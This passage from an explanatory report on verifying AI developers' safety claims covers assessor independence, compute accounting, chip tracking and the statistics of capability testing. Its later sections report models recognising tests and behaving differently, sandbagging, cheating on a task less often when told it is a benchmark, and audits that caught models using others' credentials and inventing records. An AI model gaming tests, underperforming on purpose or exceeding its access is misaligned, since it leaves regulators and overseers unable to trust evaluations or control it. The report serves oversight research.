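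Payment arrangements are less clear. METR's usual policy is not to accept payment. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful because it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should not count it as independent verification.

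### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called the promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had seen outside assessors bargaining for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. The three may hold a grudge, but they knew the arrangements at first hand, and the published terms support their account.

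Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine is not neutral either, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Thezvi, who welcomes the programme and thinks well of the assessors, points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most important omission for a regulator who has to rely on OpenAI's frontier safety policy.

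OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. AI companies have good reason to be cautious, since an assessor's staff could carry trade secrets to a competitor. But OpenAI had promised employee-like access without mentioning these limits, so an official who relied on that promise in September would have expected much more access than the assessors got in November.

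The disagreement became public again in early December, less than three weeks after the announcement. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's scope as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial, and that Apollo could ask for more. He said the training run was OpenAI's largest so far and that the assessors had its transcripts and monitoring records.

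Neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the dispute is about refusal and how much is about timing. The terms at least allowed Apollo to complain in public. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

What Apollo can conclude depends heavily on which records it can see. One claim it has to assess is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. Suppose Apollo picked 3,000 transcripts at random, read them all and found no such attempt. It could then be 95% confident that fewer than about one transcript in 1,000 contained one. If OpenAI's models had produced a million transcripts, nearly 1,000 of them could still contain an attempt. If OpenAI picked the 3,000, or took them all from one training run, Apollo could infer very little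 about the rest.

Reading more transcripts is difficult for a small team. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic has also chosen its own assessors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first assessor Anthropic named was Accenture, a large consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic says assessors have access comparable to an employee's and can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. It acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

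Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and since December 2025 the two companies have run a joint business group. Accenture therefore risks losing other income if it upsets Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence on this point from credit ratings. Researchers compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

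On the other hand, Accenture can provide far more staff than a non-profit. A six-person team from METR has employee-level access at Anthropic, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told the magazine that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its assessors to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of examiners on site. A team of six can still answer a narrow question well, but someone has to choose the question, and much of the company will go unexamined.

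Anthropic is discussing trials in which non-profits would use their own money. The company would not pay the assessors a fee, but it could still limit what they see and publish, as METR's study of research speed showed.

### Four levels of assurance

An official who hears that outsiders have "audited" a model needs to know how much the auditors took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Higher levels require auditors to have more non-public evidence, which can include information about models' inner workings, training processes, and the allocation of computing power, as well as internal records of decisions and interviews with staff.

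At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this level as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, where the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company.

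At the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take even less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. Only AAL-4 would let them rule out significant deception by the company. For example, an auditor who reads activity records copied by the developer has to assume that the copy is complete. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be able to establish this without relying on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and call for research and trials to make them so.

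By these descriptions, METR's study of Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, because it used internal records and staff interviews to answer a question about the whole company. OpenAI's programme involves similarly private evidence but narrower questions, so most of it is closer to AAL-1. The level doesn't show how good the assessor is. The level also depends on the claim being assessed, since a month with one training run might be enough to judge that run but not OpenAI's internal use of its models.

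The paper's contributors include staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would probably get more work if governments adopted its advice. But they placed current practice, including their own, at the lowest of the four levels. They also want rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, people moving between AI companies and auditors would face a waiting period, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper calls for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their auditors.

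### Choices for a regulator

Gujarat's reform suggests one alternative. A regulator could collect a levy from AI developers, choose an assessor for each and pay a fixed fee that covers the work. A second team could repeat part of each assessment, at least for questions with checkable answers. Because qualified assessors are scarce, the regulator would probably have to choose them by expertise as well as at random. A developer could be allowed to object to a particular person on security grounds, but not to choose the replacement.

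Redaction is easier to fix than the shortage of assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a shortened report and give the full one to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators.

| Design choice | Gujarat's new system | OpenAI's programme | Anthropic's programme | Stronger choice for a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | Researchers, at random | OpenAI | Anthropic | The regulator, from a qualified list |
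| Who pays? | A central pool, at a fixed rate | METR takes no fee; terms for the others are unclear | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no fee | A levy on all developers |
| What may the assessor see? | Pollution at the plant, with unannounced repeat checks | Agreed models, records and staff | Access described as similar to an employee's, though METR's study excluded some topics | Anything relevant to the question, with every refusal on record |
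| Who may redact? | Auditors reported directly to the regulator | OpenAI, for confidential information | Anthropic, for non-public information in METR's report | The developer, in the public version only |
| Who receives the findings? | The plant and the regulator | OpenAI, and the public after redaction | Anthropic, and the public after redaction in METR's case | The regulator in full, and the public in a shortened version |

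## Technical checks on AI training and capability

Even an assessor whom the regulator chooses and pays needs a way to test a developer's claims, and the method depends on the claim. The claim "no such system is being trained" is about how the developer uses its computers, "this model cannot do it" is about an existing model, and "nothing dangerous is imminent" is about models that don't exist yet.

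### "No such system is being trained"

Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. The chips are expensive, come from a handful of factories and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could track them more easily than ideas or software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks: checking that a company's computers did the work it declares, and checking that the declaration leaves out no large piece of work.

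Compute accounting checks for omissions, much like the uranium bookkeeping that inspectors used in South Africa. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It reports using 5 million to train a model and 1.9 million to serve customers. The remaining 300,000 chip-hours are enough to run a little over 400 chips all month, so the company has to show that those chips were idle.

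Power meters can help inspectors detect undeclared computing, because a working chip draws more electricity than an idle one. According to Baker and colleagues, a large undeclared job would make the declared work look oddly slow, push power use above what the declared work needs, or change the detailed pattern of the readings. But the inspector must first estimate how much computing each declared job should take, and nobody yet has a complete method for this. If the estimate for a company with 100,000 chips were off by 5%, 5,000 chips could be doing something else. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). At the lower figure, those 5,000 chips could do the same training in twice the time.

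Signed training records would be more precise. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved software. That software could compute digital fingerprints of the training code, the data and the resulting model. A fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip would sign a record of these fingerprints with a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. An inspector could follow these records from one stage of training to the next to confirm that the model in use came from the declared code and data.

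Developers have already released a limited version of such records as open-source software. Baker and colleagues also outline a way to make the records complete, so that a company could not leave one out, but this depends on chips that are very hard to tamper with. Manufacturers have had mixed success at best in making such chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

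### Re-running a sample of the work

An inspector who doesn't trust the developer's chips could repeat part of the training on other computers. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. The developer would give the inspector fingerprints of all the checkpoints, along with the code and data used between them. After receiving these, the inspector would pick some segments of the training at random, load the checkpoint at the start of each, repeat the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

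If 1% of the segments are misdeclared, one random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 random checks all miss them is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Share of segments misdeclared | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
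| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

If a training run has 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them takes only 3% of the original computing. But the detection figures assume that a check always exposes a false segment. Two honest runs of the same training may differ slightly, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance, and a false record might fall within it. If checks caught only half of the false segments they examined, 300 checks would find a 1% misdeclaration 78% of the time. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors would need further tests for false records, and that researchers still have to develop some of them.

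An inspector who re-runs sampled segments learns nothing about computers that the company has not declared. A company could declare one training run honestly and carry out another in a different data centre. The inspector could re-run every declared segment and find no fault, because the company left the second run off its list.

### Computers that nobody declared

Inspectors would have to track the chips to rule out hidden data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer this to searching for buildings, because many small data centres can train one model together. Inspectors would count the chips at the factory or in declared data centres, then use cameras and repeat visits to check they stay where they should. Inspectors could also help to confirm a chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers around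 the world, since the delay shows roughly how far away it is. That again requires a chip that its owner cannot tamper with.

New chips are easier to track than those already sold. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors count the chips in military data centres. Training a model of a given ability also takes fewer chips each year, because better methods reduce the computing needed. Estimates of this reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. At those rates, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train this year would take between about 170 and 3,300 next year, and an inspection system that ignored groups of fewer than 5,000 chips would miss it.

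People working on a hidden project can also reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%, compared with 10% for ten people. Real chances are not independent because colleagues influence one another, but secrecy is still harder in a large project. As AI takes over more of the research, developers will need fewer people to commit a violation, and this check will weaken.

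Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. Each would cover both declared and undeclared work, so one layer could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they computed | Some features exist, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
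| Power and other sensors | Measurements are compared with declared work, parts of which inspectors re-run | Possible to add to existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence with or without cooperation | Already exists |

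The three technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until engineers have built and attacked working versions. Scher and Thiergart likewise judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. But they thought one type of secure device, which engineers could fit to existing chips, might take less than two years to design and test.

Both papers mainly consider rival governments, which can hide far more than a company can. A regulator inspecting a company in its own country has an easier job, provided the law lets it enter data centres, question staff and demand purchase records. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. An inspector inside a data centre, for instance, does not need a chip that reports its location.

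### "This model cannot do it"

Training records can show which model a developer made, but not what it can do. To assess its capabilities, testers give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful act. They first need to check that the developer has not sent them a weaker model than the one in use, which they can do by comparing the two models' fingerprints.

Suppose a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate were 1%, 300 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the success rate after *n* straight failures is 3/*n*.

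A low success rate can still be dangerous. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and trying again may cost very little. To bring the upper bound on the success rate down to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten tries at each of 30 tasks. Even if the testers had drawn those tasks at random from all the relevant ones, the model might still be able to do almost 10% of the full set. Testers don't draw tasks at random, because nobody has a list of every way to cause harm.

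Elicitation also limits what tests can show, because a model may do much better with suitable tools, more time or expert instructions. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.5% of attempts with simple tools and 20% with better ones. It would have a 22% chance of failing 300 times in a row with the simple tools. The tester would correctly report a low success rate with those tools, but the regulator might wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

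### When a model recognises the test

The calculation assumes that a model performs as well in a test as it would elsewhere. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they’re being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who suggested that safety tests should also measure a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Models may respond in different ways when they recognise a test. O’Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview for policymakers, distinguishes sandbagging, which is deliberately poor performance on tests of ability, from appearing safer or more cooperative than the model really is.

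Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, wrote that models' recognition that they are being tested had already affected some results in tests of their behavior. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that test recognition in Chinese models had risen within months from almost nothing to near the level in American models.

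Models that recognize a test do not always behave more safely in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behavior in a safety test and in similar real work. The test measured whether an agent respected warnings it came across. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. It also reports that in 57% to 84% of test cases the models stated in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases.

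Models' results depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, they succeeded 23% of the time, perhaps because they took the genuine warnings for a trick. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose changed the results a lot. The real cases only roughly matched the test cases, and both researchers published the study through OpenAI, whose models look better as a result of the findings. Still, the study shows that bad test results can also be misleading.

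In a small experiment a week later, a model behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the effect that regulators fear more. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same statement made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice called the work very tentative, and it covered a single artificial task, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

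On 3 December 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models recognise tests more easily with each generation. According to Infobae, the company said that a setting that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next, even if testers build it from real conversations. As a result, a developer may overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

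Testers often look for such signs in the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this evidence may be getting weaker. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published the day before OpenAI's post, that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI based this warning on its own tests of models before release. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. If the reasoning becomes less informative, both the monitor and the tester lose evidence.

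Running the same test more often does not expose a model that recognises the test and hides its ability, just as more laboratory tests would not have exposed Volkswagen's software. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability and half of those hide it whenever they recognise a test. If every model recognises the test, and the test catches every dangerous model that does not hide its ability, it would expose 100 models and pass 900, including 100 that have the ability. A model that passed would therefore have an 11% chance of having the ability, whether the testers made 300 attempts or 300,000.

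### Can a test show that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of behavioural testing can support the strongest safety claims, such as that a model has no hidden goal, because a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They reviewed 21 laws, policies and other instruments, and placed California's SB 53 among those that rely on claims outsiders cannot verify with their usual access.

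Seth and Sankarapu's argument is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for specific questions, such as whether a model shows a certain bias or exceeds a narrow level of ability. Testing can also prove that a model has a dangerous ability, because one clear success is enough. Their objection to relying on behavioural tests is strongest for hidden goals and deception, where the model's behaviour may determine what the tester sees.

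They propose adding evidence from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical test that looks for a pattern in the model's internal numbers as it works. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. How often a flag is right, however, depends on how common deception is. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, the probe would flag about 97 of those and 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be right. Outside assessors also rarely get access to a model's internal numbers, and Seth and Sankarapu agree that methods for studying them are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone.

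The reply to their argument is that a regulator rarely needs proof to judge whether the risk is low enough to allow a model's release, and several imperfect checks can help it decide. In its December post, OpenAI recommended combining fixed tests, observation of models in training and real use, and audits in which AI agents search for failures, saying that together these give stronger evidence than any one of them. Infobae reported that the audits had found models using other people's credentials and inventing records. Such audits do not show how often a model does these things in ordinary use.

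In the earlier example, 100 of the 900 models that passed the test were dangerous. If examining the models' internals exposed 60 of these, and records of real use exposed half of the other 40, 20 dangerous models would remain among the 820 that passed every check. These extra checks would reduce the chance that a model that passed was dangerous from 11% to 2.4%.

That improvement requires checks that fail for different reasons. If every check relied on the model's written reasoning, a model whose reasoning revealed nothing might pass them all, and the chance would stay near 11%. The monitoring problem that AISI describes could weaken several checks at once. In a letter to the prime minister in November, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques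 would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Evidence from several checks may justify releasing a particular model with particular safeguards, but it gives much less support to assurances about later models.

### "Nothing dangerous is imminent"

A developer usually forecasts by testing a series of models, including unreleased ones and checkpoints from unfinished training runs. It plots their scores against time or computing power and extends the trend. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which relates a model's ability to a task's difficulty, shows how this works. Suppose ability rises by one unit a month and a model is now three units short of a dangerous task's difficulty:

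| Months from now | Units short of the task's difficulty | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | −1 | 73% |

A steady rise in ability takes the model from rare to frequent success in a few months. The date depends heavily on the pace. The model would reach 50% success in six months if its ability rose by half a unit a month, and in six weeks if it rose by two units a month.

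A model can also fail every attempt shortly before its successors become dangerous. A model six units short of succeeding half the time would succeed about once in 400 attempts, so it would have a 48% chance of failing all of 300 attempts. If its successors improved by one unit a month, they would succeed half the time within six months, yet the tester could truthfully report 300 failures. A developer that wanted an early warning would also have to test easier versions of the task.

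Barnett and Thiergart point out that forecasts based on a trend are reliable only if forecasters track everything that drives it, including changes in data, training methods and computing power. They think this may be feasible if the law requires developers to report such changes honestly. But few generations of models may appear before one is dangerous, which would leave little time to test a company's forecasts. They propose that developers list and justify the assumptions behind their forecasts for outside experts to review, and that development stop if the justification is inadequate.

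Models' ability to recognize tests also makes trends in their scores harder to interpret, because successive models may differ in how hard they try as well as in ability. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower on some of OpenAI's biological tests, and worries that the model might have underperformed on purpose. A real loss of skill, chance or weaker elicitation could also explain the drop.

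Outsiders can repeat a forecast using public models, but the results may be months out of date. The business magazine Inc. Russia, summarising AISI's letter, reports that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. METR could include unreleased models in its estimate of Anthropic's pace only because Anthropic gave it the data. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models.

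The letter also shows how much outsiders depend on developers' figures. OpenAI's researchers each managed AI agents that did nearly six working days' worth of work a day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. This suggests that research may soon speed up, although AISI said that shortages of chips or data could slow progress. AISI also acknowledged that many of its figures came from the companies' own assessments.

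To repeat a forecast, a regulator would need the checkpoints, their dates, the computing power used to train each one, and the full test results, including failures. The training records that an inspector would use to re-run training already contain most of this. The regulator could also ask the company to estimate the probability of a dangerous ability before each large training run, then compare the estimates with the results. If a company estimated a 10% chance before each of 20 runs, a dangerous ability should appear in about two of them. If one appeared in eight, that would show the company's estimates were far too low.

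### Checking without exposing secrets

All these checks require information that developers want to protect, above all a model's weights. Devices that monitor chips could also be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs and take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nothing has been added.

Some checks require developers to disclose very little. Scher and Thiergart describe limiting how fast data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group could still send text to customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. An inspector could confirm the limit by examining the cables and equipment, without seeing any code. Power meters also reveal less than training records do, but they are less precise.

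Confidential Computing may help when a check needs the model itself. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the regulator supplies encrypted tests. Protected hardware runs only a program that both have approved, and releases a signed result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". This keeps the tests hidden from the developer and the model hidden from the regulator. AISI has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops such tools. But the method relies on the same chip security that has often failed.

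Another option is a small computing centre that the regulator and the developer both guard. The regulator supplies and runs the computers, and the developer controls what leaves the building. Inspectors could re-run training there or test a model without taking a copy away. Nobody has yet built such a centre that is secure enough for rival states, but a company and its own government could probably accept a simpler version.

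A regulator that receives only "pass" or "fail" learns little when a test is badly designed or the model recognises that it is being tested. Investigating an odd result often means reading what the model did and running new tests, which exposes more of the developer's secrets. A regulator could use the automatic check for routine questions and send a few inspectors, bound by secrecy rules, to examine the rest on the developer's premises.
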